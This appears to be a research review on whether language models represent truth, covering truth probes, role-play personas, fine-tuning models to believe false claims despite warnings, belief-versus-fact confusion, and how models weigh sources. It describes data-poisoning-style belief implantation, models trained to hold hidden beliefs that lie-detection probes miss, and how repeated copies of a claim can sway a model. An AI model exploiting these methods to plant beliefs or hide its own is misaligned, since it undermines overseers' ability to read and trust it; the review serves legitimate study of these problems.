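A probe with two classes has to label every statement true or false, even one about a town that never appeared in the model's training text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third class. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned gives it enough support, and false if its negation has enough support. If neither has enough support, the statement belongs in the third class. A probe's training labels, however, come from maps and reference books, so they may not match what the model has learned. If the model has never encountered Bissau, "Bissau is in Congo" is neither true nor false for it, but the probe is trained to classify the statement as false.

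They tested 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For the third class, "neither", they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They compared three common two-class probes, including the one from *The Geometry of Truth*, and counted a statement as "neither" when a probe's output was too uncertain to assign either class. The probes did moderately well on the topic they were trained on and poorly on the other topics. The probes also often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence, and some did so for fragments like "the city of", which make no claim.

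Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe that examines every token in the statement and has a separate classifier for each of the three classes. It transferred better to new topics. They also tested whether its truth direction affects what the model writes. Just before the last part of a statement, they shifted the activations $h$ along the direction:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha\,\theta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. They measured how much this changed the probability of the correct ending, compared with a random ending of the same length. On a standardized scale, the effect was 0.439 for their probe and 0.155 for the simple subtraction of averages. Another two-class probe reached 0.411 even though it transferred poorly, so a direction can influence what a model writes without being a general truth direction.

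This result conflicts with *The Geometry of Truth* less than it may seem to. Marks and Tegmark asked only whether true and false statements separate, and they found the most general directions in a model five times the size of the largest one here. A two-class probe also scores lower here because it is tested on invented statements, which it was not designed to classify. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could reconcile the findings by proposing that models have some truth directions that apply broadly and others that apply only to one domain, and that a probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of both. Training on all the domains together still produced a general direction.

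Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent true and false as opposites, because the directions for the two classes don't point in opposite ways. The design of their classifiers could produce this result by itself. Suppose a model has one axis for truth and another for familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and those with invented names at (0, −1). True and false are then exact opposites on the truth axis. Subtracting the average of the other two classes gives (1.5, 1) as the direction for "true" and (−1.5, 1) for "false". The cosine between these directions is −0.38, rather than the −1 of exact opposites, because both also have to separate real names from invented ones.

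Familiarity seems to affect how models judge truth. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented statements with statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They put 100 statements of one kind in the prompt as accepted beliefs, then asked 21 models whether ordinary true statements were true, false or neither. Invented statements generally disrupted the answers more than fictional ones did. The models often changed their answers on more than half of the statements they had previously called true. But "neither" counted as a change, so the models didn't necessarily start calling true statements false. A long list of meaningless names may simply have made "neither" look like the expected answer.

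In a second version, Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the invented or fictional statements labeled as true. The difference between the two kinds was weaker but generally in the same direction. The researchers matched the letter patterns of the invented names to those of real or fictional ones, so odd spelling probably doesn't explain the whole result.

### What the current speaker would say

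A probe that detects what is true should give the same reading when a language model plays a character whose beliefs are wrong. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The probe readings for these statements also moved towards "true".

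Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations. The usual way to do this is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along the direction and leave the rest alone. If $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activations are

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Removing these directions reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. If the models' answers had depended on them, the scholar should have gone back to modern opinions. For instance, if the role had raised the rate of affirmed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would lower the rate to about 57%. A probe placed where the model writes its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

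So a probe can predict what a model is about to say even if the direction it reads plays little part in producing the answer. This is consistent with the interventions in *The Geometry of Truth*, because pushing activations hard along a direction can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and used only linear probes. The models may also hold the same information in directions that the probes missed, in which case removing one copy would leave others that could still produce the answer.

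Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller shifts in the probe's scores. For each of 15 historical characters, they compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an ether carries light waves. They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

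Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but raised the probe's score for falsehoods the character believes by only 0.05. The character's opinions had some influence, since the scores for these falsehoods rose relative to those for falsehoods the character rejects, for all 15 characters. Ghosh studied one character in four model families, and Sturgeon and colleagues studied fifteen in two, so how closely a probe tracks the speaker's beliefs may depend on the model, the character or how the researchers built the probe.

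Their figures also suggest that the probe may respond partly to how often people have asserted a claim. Falsehoods that people once widely believed had an average score of 0.43 after fine-tuning, which implies that they began at about 0.38. Even that starting score, from before the model took on a role, was well above the score for ordinary falsehoods. However, a model that is unsure about nineteenth-century physics could give the same result.

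Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more thorough method, which trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview and then on its own self-descriptions in that role. The probe score rose by 0.12, still a small amount, but the behavior changed a great deal. When challenged, this model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, compared with 14% after ordinary fine-tuning. It drew on them in later reasoning 70% of the time, compared with 35%. Judged by its answers, this model came fairly close to believing the falsehoods, which the small rise in the probe score would not have suggested. (Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly, moved the probe further, by 0.28 for falsehoods about historical atrocities.)

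A model can learn that a belief belongs to one speaker. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a claim and that the claim is false. The model acted as if the claim were true only when the prompt identified it as Qwen3. This fits the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, in which a small network computed both the true and the false answer and output one or the other depending on the speaker.

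### What a probe result can support

A successful probe is evidence about the kinds of statements, speakers and models it was tested on. For plain facts about places and words, there is good evidence that large models represent something close to truth, because the probes also work on negated statements, where a probe that tracked likelihood would go wrong. The evidence is much weaker for misconceptions. A probe result alone doesn't show that the model will say what the probe classifies as true, or that the model's answer depends on the representation the probe detects.

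The most demanding use would be catching a model that says one thing and believes another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. They found that probes that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these models, and concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

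No probe, however well designed, can correctly label every sentence as true or false. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. One example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true if the probe scores it as false, and false if the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma trained a small probe on 120 sentences and found that its scores on sentences like this were erratic.

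The argument rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but not one that is reliable about geography or medicine. Jansma's probe also misclassified two of 36 ordinary test sentences, both about arithmetic, including "five times seven is thirty-five". Such mistakes are a bigger problem than the argument for anyone who wants to use a probe.

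## Can a model keep fiction, denial and mere belief apart from fact?

Language models seldom mistake famous fiction for fact. They can describe Harry Potter's school in detail and will also explain that it doesn't exist. Yet researchers have trained models to accept an invented story as true, using documents with warnings at the start and end that the story is false. Novels, denials and reports of somebody's opinion all contain claims that the writer doesn't assert, so a model that learns such a claim as fact has misread the text.

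### Training on stories marked as false

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences before and after each document, stating that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim. They measured each copy's belief with 50 questions per claim in four formats, including some that test whether the model is only repeating a phrase.

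| Treatment | Answers that treat the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with warnings placed in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 15.3% |

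The model mostly rejected the claims when it had the documents in its prompt, so it can understand the warnings. But the warnings have little effect when the model learns the content through training. Adding a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference.

Other labels did no better. Mayne and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the claims labeled as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true. Its rate of belief in the claims rose from 12% to over 97% with every label they tried. They also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

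Sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" worked much better. The 7% in the table comes from documents denying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, is a dentist. The model also denied this when asked an open question, but it still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank, because repeating the denial had linked the name with the profession. Leaving words about dentistry out of the loss reduced the rate to 1.6%.

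The effect can extend from claims to behavior. Mayne and colleagues wrote chats in which an assistant behaves badly, with a warning at the top that a model should not respond this way. After training on these chats, Qwen3-30B misbehaved at rates they call comparable to those from training without the warning, though they didn't see this in every model. A forum post, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, gives a more favorable reading of the same results, because the rates with the warning fell between those for bad chats without it and those for good chats.

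The post compares this with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during reinforcement learning that it may cheat on its task, hoping that it won't cheat once they remove that permission. This often works well, though not completely, which is surprising if models ignore such framing. The two findings may concern different effects, since Mayne and colleagues mostly test for the same claim or behavior that the training text contains, whereas inoculation may mainly stop one bad habit from spreading to others.

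### How deeply a model holds an implanted claim

A model could give the trained answer without absorbing what it implies. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three tests of how deeply a model has absorbed a claim: whether it uses the claim in related tasks, whether it holds to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for things it learned in pretraining. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and a method that edits individual facts inside the network.

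One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the fine-tuned model and the prompted one generally applied the false claims in tasks like these. Editing the network often changed one consequence of a claim but left the others unchanged.

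The researchers also challenged the fine-tuned and prompted models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave way, while the fine-tuned one usually kept to the claim and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Slocum and colleagues also had a fine-tuned Qwen3 32B write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before it answered, but this had a negligible effect on how often it gave the false answer.

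Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text. Two differences may explain why the belief rate for Ed Sheeran's gold medal was nevertheless high. Mayne and colleagues had adjusted the training recipe to implant claims more strongly, and a false sports result contradicts far less of what a model has learned than a false law of gravity does.

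A probe trained on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that appeared only in a prompt, which the model readily abandoned under pressure. A standard truth probe therefore can't distinguish claims the model will stick to from claims it will easily give up, much as the probes in the role-playing experiments followed the character.

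Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 before testing it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all of those about events after the model's training data ended. Even when a probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. Part of one probe responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than web text does.

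### Why the warnings have so little effect

The training loss may partly explain this. Predicting "Ed Sheeran" as the winner lowers the loss on every document about the race, whether or not there is a warning at the top. A model could learn to predict the name only after a warning, but it could also learn that Sheeran won, and nothing in these documents would raise the loss if it did. A denial within the sentence is different because the model learns to predict the denial itself instead of the claim that Sheeran won.

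Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to predict the documents without accepting the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained Qwen3.5-35B on the documents with repeated warnings, together with chat answers to 150 questions about the claim. None of the answers supported it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as one trained without those answers, with loss falling from 2.00 to 1.12 in both cases, but it kept rejecting the claim in chat. When the researchers removed the chat answers and continued training, the model's belief in the claim rose quickly.

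They conclude that models have an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true, meaning that training has a built-in tendency to arrive at this solution over others that fit the data equally well. This describes the outcome more than it explains it, because they leave the origin of the bias open. A short additional experiment may offer a clue. When they put a paragraph describing the claim in the prompt, but did not train the model to predict that paragraph, the model did not come to believe the claim at all. It could presumably copy the claim from the prompt, so storing it would have improved its predictions less.

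A second explanation is that the fine-tuning text contains too little to contradict the story. Adding the real winner, Noah Lyles, to the documents more than halved the belief rate. In an unpublished run that the researchers describe from memory, half the documents supported the claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more far-fetched claims was close to zero.

Fine-tuning may also differ from pretraining in ways that matter here. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original network unchanged. Changing the size of that set didn't change the result, but they haven't tested training the whole network. Pretraining also spreads each claim among trillions of tokens on other subjects. Models may have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn what the warnings imply, although a small attempt to teach them this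 had mixed or negative results.

A label naming the source might work better than a bare denial. *gabeorosan's shortform* reported that labelling a document as the work of a known fiction author reduced the model's belief in it. gabeorosan later attributed this largely to differences in phrasing and to the model learning to disbelieve that one claim.

### Why models don't believe in Hogwarts

Several readers of *Negation Neglect* objected that if models generally ignored such labels, they should have come out of pretraining treating Harry Potter as real. Some suspect that the effect occurs only in fine-tuning. Mayne and colleagues reply that many other documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. A model can learn from those that the character is fictional, even if it learns nothing from a label on the novels.

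The reply is plausible but hard to test on web text. Retracted scientific papers are a natural test case, because journals often leave the paper online with a short notice at the top. In some early checks, the researchers found that some models gave a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but correctly said the paper had been retracted when asked about the study. But the models might have learned the findings from copies made before the retraction, so this doesn't establish that they ignored the notice.

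A model can also use its knowledge of fiction to reject an unlabeled story. When one of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about a magnitude 9 earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023, the model often recalled the event in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, such as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. Dies and colleagues found that familiar fiction disturbs a model's judgments less than unfamiliar inventions do, which also suggests that models handle known fiction separately.

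Models more easily absorb invented events as fact when the events have no such surroundings. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated realistic news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about events that never happened. They trained several base models on ordinary web text mixed with these documents, which made up one in twenty of the total. The models improved on multiple-choice questions about the events, and larger models improved more. But their scores also rose, by slightly less, on questions about events left out of training, so some of the gain must come from learning what these generated stories tend to contain.

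Fiction also teaches models things that reference works don't. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. They trained one on two billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and half a billion words of novels. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the copy trained partly on novels guessed 63% of hidden words correctly, and the Wikipedia-only copy guessed 65%. The copy trained partly on novels was worse at some personal names, perhaps partly because it had seen less of Wikipedia, but it was better at pronouns such as "you" and "her", at words common in dialogue, and at "could" and "would". On unseen novels, it guessed 66% of hidden words correctly, compared with 54% for the Wikipedia-only copy, and its loss was about one bit per word lower.

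Roland and So conclude that novels teach a model about people who talk, speculate and judge one another's intentions. They didn't test whether this helps the model separate what a character believes from what has happened, but following a plot often requires that. Larger models seem to make this distinction better. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models in which sensitivity to what a character knows increased with size.

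### What a user believes

Models are worse at tracking a real person's mistaken belief when that person is the user. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, gives an example in the university's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering 10%.

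Zou's group had built a test of this ability, and *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) first applied it to older models. The 2025 journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. In one task, the user states a belief ("I believe that...") and then asks whether they hold it ("Do I believe that...?"). The right answer is yes, even if the claim is false. Accuracy fell from 98.2% on true claims to 64.4% on false ones for GPT-4o, and from over 90% to 14.4% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

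The models did much better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the sentence began "Mary believes that", the drop in accuracy was only 1.6%. These models were about 91% accurate at judging whether claims were true. So they can usually identify both what is true and what Mary believes. They seem to go wrong mainly when the user holds the false belief.

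*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) reports that models often answer a different question from the one asked. Ten open models were given the same task with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", their accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was about 14 points lower for true claims. A model that checks the claim itself would produce this pattern, since it would tend to deny that the user doubts something true.

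The models' written reasoning supports this account. In about 43% of the sampled answers, the model checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those answers were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim tested whether checking causes the errors by adding an instruction to the prompt. For four expressions such as "I think" and "I am certain", forbidding the model to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and requiring it to check lowered accuracy to 37.2%. The models therefore mostly have the ability to keep belief apart from fact. Correcting a user about the brain is often helpful, but it is a mistake if the user has asked for a record of what they think, or if a psychiatrist needs to know what a patient believes.

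The opposite error is to let a user's statement change the answer to a factual question. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put 3,462 false claims into 19 kinds of wording. After a line like "The capital of France is London", they asked the model whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted a model as following the user only if it answered no for Paris and yes for London, and they used only facts it had got right without the line. Of the 18 models, 16 got enough facts right to be included.

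Some of the differences were sensible. Models were less likely to accept a claim when the user attributed it to a brother's belief or qualified it with "might" than when it was phrased in most other ways. They were more likely to accept one that cited an authority. But a command to remember the claim, or a tone suited to a small child, also made it more persuasive, though neither is evidence. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive versions, but this is less clearly a mistake, because the user may want an answer based on that assumption. In two of the three families, larger models followed the user less than smaller ones. Post-trained models generally followed the user less than base models, but the post-trained Qwen3-8B followed the user 18.1% more than its base version.

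It is uncertain how far these weaknesses remain in the strongest current models. As the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll notes, the journal study tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1. Developers have since replaced them. Nguyen and Salim tested models including the Qwen 3.5 series from 2026 and still found the problem with users' beliefs, but they tested no closed frontier models. Du and colleagues tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters. The evidence that a weakness persists in larger models is strongest for the failure to learn from warnings, which Mayne and colleagues found in every model they fine-tuned, including one with 397 billion parameters.

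## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Learning from reliable sources can help a model predict other text. Suppose an encyclopedia and an anonymous forum post give different accounts of a little-known bridge, and the model later reads engineering papers and travel diaries that agree with the encyclopedia. The model will predict those texts better if it absorbed the encyclopedia's account than if it absorbed the forum post's. After many such cases, ordinary training might lead the model to learn more from a new encyclopedia article than from a new forum post. Researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Training changes how the network learns, although nobody designed it to do so. If this happens reliably, it could partly make up for the weakness found in *Negation Neglect*, where models absorbed false claims despite explicit warnings.

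### Random tags and famous people

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with Pythia 2.8B, an open base model. They replaced most of the names in a set of 4,000 famous people with aliases, which were random strings. In the first stage, they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about these aliases, such as that xyz was a queen. They also trained it on separate definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

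Each definition began with one of two tags that stood for its source. The tags were random strings, so the model had no reason to prefer either one. Definitions with the first tag always fit the answers, while those with the second never did. For instance, a definition with the second tag might identify abc as Socrates when, in the answers, abc lived in the UK.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions. When they then tested it on questions about these aliases, it answered more correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. The loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, so the model memorized them about equally well but made more use of those from the reliable source.

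In *Negation Neglect*, training did not penalize the model for ignoring the warnings, whereas here the first-stage questions rewarded the model for using one source and not the other.

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed definitions based on whether they fit the answers. When the tags were 95% reliable, it absorbed wrong definitions from the reliable source more than correct ones from the unreliable source, even though its training also included answers that showed which definitions were correct.

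The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Smaller models may have learned too little about Socrates to detect that he never lived in the UK. A much smaller network trained from scratch on a number puzzle also showed the effect, though weakly.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also defined some new aliases with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on aliases defined with the reliable tag, which it should not have done if it had learned to trust that tag. The researchers can't explain this result, and it reversed when they combined the two stages into one. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat two sources differently, but it is less clear that the model learned to trust the reliable one.

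### How a source's record could change learning

For every training example, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the network's numbers. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for reducing the loss on a definition and $g_q$ the gradient for reducing the loss on a question about the same alias. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

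$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition without answering the question any better.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradient directions for the second-stage definitions before training on them. Definitions with the reliable tag had gradients that more closely matched those of the questions. The first stage had apparently changed the network so that learning from the source with that tag carried over to related questions.

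They suspect that this comes from training in small batches, the groups of examples that the computer averages over before each adjustment. Earlier research suggests that small batches favor solutions where the gradients of different examples agree. The effect weakened as the batches grew and nearly vanished when one batch held almost all the data. But the models trained with large batches also learned less overall, so this is only weak evidence for their explanation.

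Alternatively, the model may store which tag came with an alias and retrieve it when answering. A probe found no trace of the tag in the activations when the definitions had their usual word order, which makes this explanation less likely. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect at a higher level, as the model inferring a source's reliability because that would explain the rest of its training text. That account is compatible with the gradients but doesn't explain how the network makes the inference.

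### Marking the useful text

A source marker can also help a model decide what to store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of invented people and measured how many bits of information each network retained. One eighth of the text was useful, meaning it repeated each person's details 100 times during training. The rest was junk, drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in the text.

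When the useful facts were repeated 100 times, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the networks stored by a factor of up to 20. With 300 repetitions, the loss fell to a factor of 3, and even with 1,000, the networks stored somewhat less than they had with 100 repetitions and no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the networks what it meant. This reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 with 100 repetitions, and eliminated it with 300.

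A web page's domain name already identifies its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name before each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens, while one trained without domain names needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The method helped at every size tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

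The model can benefit without recognizing the sites. Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average, and labeling each document with a two- or three-word topic did almost as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from grouping the documents. The model may learn to give more weight to the better groups, or it may only learn what each group is like. With addresses, the score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. Training on more text without addresses raised it to 37.8%, so the addresses may not have helped with truth in particular.

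The names do matter when someone uses the finished model. The model got 60.9% on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site came before the question, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. It had evidently learned to write differently for different kinds of site, much as with the personas discussed earlier.

Later work only partly confirmed the gains. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tried to reproduce Gao and colleagues' method on another dataset and found no improvement. When they kept full URLs on 90% of the text throughout training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion to reach the same average score, but only if the prompt included five solved examples. The examples may have been needed because models trained with such labels are worse at working out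 the hidden context from a short prompt, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages, perhaps because the labels had usually supplied that context.

Giving the model a score for a document's quality did not help more than giving it the document's web address. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that scores for educational value sped up training when given to a tenth of a point, but not when rounded to whole numbers. Adding the finer scores to the addresses brought no lasting benefit. If the model mainly needed to know which pages were better, the rounded scores should have helped somewhat.

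*MAPLE* (2026) found that labels for a text's geographic origin improved prediction in models from 500 million to 3 billion parameters. At least one large production model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), trained with the type, language, domain and source of each document at the start. So there is fair evidence that source labels make training more efficient in models of up to 8 billion parameters. These benchmark gains don't show whether the labels also make a model less likely to absorb false claims from poor sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest to testing this, but used only artificial data.

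### Useful for prediction or right about the world

Both the junk and the useful text in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment described invented people, so the junk was no less true. It was useless only because so little of it was repeated. An accurate list of a factory's serial numbers would be junk in the same sense.

A source can also be wrong and still be very useful for prediction. Suppose a tourist board gives a mountain's height as 2,310 meters, and 90 guidebooks copy the figure. A survey team measures the mountain at 2,284 meters, and ten engineering reports use that result. A model that learns the tourist board's figure can predict the height given in 90 of the 100 later documents, while one that learns the survey's figure can predict it in ten. In the tag experiment's terms, the tourist board is the reliable source, although the survey team is right about the mountain.

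The two kinds of reliability coincide when later text depends on the mountain itself, as climbers' altimeter readings and aviation charts do. Without such text, a model would have to judge the sources by how they agree with one another, and agreement shows which sources are right only under assumptions about how they make mistakes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead such a model, because many documents appear to support them.

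### Conflicting sources in a prompt

Trained models also receive sources while answering questions, for example when a search tool puts several web pages into the prompt. The model's parameters don't change at this point, so any preference among sources must come from earlier training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured such preferences in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and asked which answer was right. Training couldn't have supplied the answer, and both versions were equally plausible.

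The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probabilities changed. If a model gave an answer a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when that answer came from a government agency and the other came from a social media user, its preference for the agency was 15 percentage points. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) similarly found that models gave more weight to claims from documents than to claims from users.

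Simply repeating a claim could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with two identical tables from social media that contradicted it.

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

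Copying the table made all 13 models prefer the social media claim, but naming a second user on a single table did not overturn their preference for the government's claim. This is nearly the opposite of how they should weigh evidence, since a claim should gain support from a second witness but not from a second copy by the same one. Anyone who can publish the same claim on several pages could exploit this weakness.

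Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they also fine-tuned a small model to give the same answers with and without the repeated table. When government and social media sources conflicted, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points without weakening the model's preference for the government source. They tested only multiple-choice answers without written reasoning, so the effect may be smaller in models that reason first.

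Preferring governments to strangers is also a very coarse judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell reliable news sites from unreliable ones. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a particular site gave a different figure and asked again. They used 132 real sites, chosen so that both popular and obscure sites included reliable and unreliable ones.

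The size of the models' revisions hardly depended on the site's reliability. It correlated at only 0.03 with the site's reliability rating and 0.07 with its popularity. These correlations pool questions about percentages with questions about national economies, which could hide a real effect, because a small revision to one answer may be numerically larger than a complete change to another. But in comparisons within the same question, the models still made the larger revision for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

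Newer and larger models were better at revising their answers when the new figure was closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing the sites. GPT-5 had the best score of the 13 models on the first measure and an ordinary score on the second. The failure to distinguish the sites is only partly due to a lack of information about them. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert-based scores. The revisions then followed the models' own ratings much more closely, though the correlation was still only 0.46. This suggests that the models have some information about which sites are reliable, but mostly don't use it unless they are asked to rate the sites first.

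Models make more use of a source's record when the prompt states it explicitly. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a village where two men forecast the river's level every week. Guan gave six models a log of forecasts and outcomes in which one man was right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10 times out of 20. On new forecasts, every model gave more credence to the better forecaster, by between 15.5 and 41.1 points on a 100-point scale.

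Guan then had the men explain other events in the village, such as a summer fever that a man might blame on the goat pens or on spirits from the burial ground. Five of the six models still favored the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points when he gave a natural cause, but his record added less than 6 points when he blamed spirits. The difference arose partly because the models gave spirits almost no credence to begin with. When Guan asked them to answer as residents of a village where spirits exist, the gap between natural causes and spirits disappeared in one of the five models but remained in the other four.

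It makes sense not to treat a good river forecaster as an authority on ghosts, but the boost for natural causes may be too large, because skill at reading the river is also poor evidence about what causes a fever. The models also matched speakers to subjects in a way that people don't. In an earlier study across 24 countries, people found meaningless New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. The models mostly did the reverse, and generally favored the scientist only when Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, though they were still meaningless. In these cases, the models seem to have judged whether the speaker was likely to say such a thing, which is what predicting text would teach them.

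## How well do current models resist false claims on the web?

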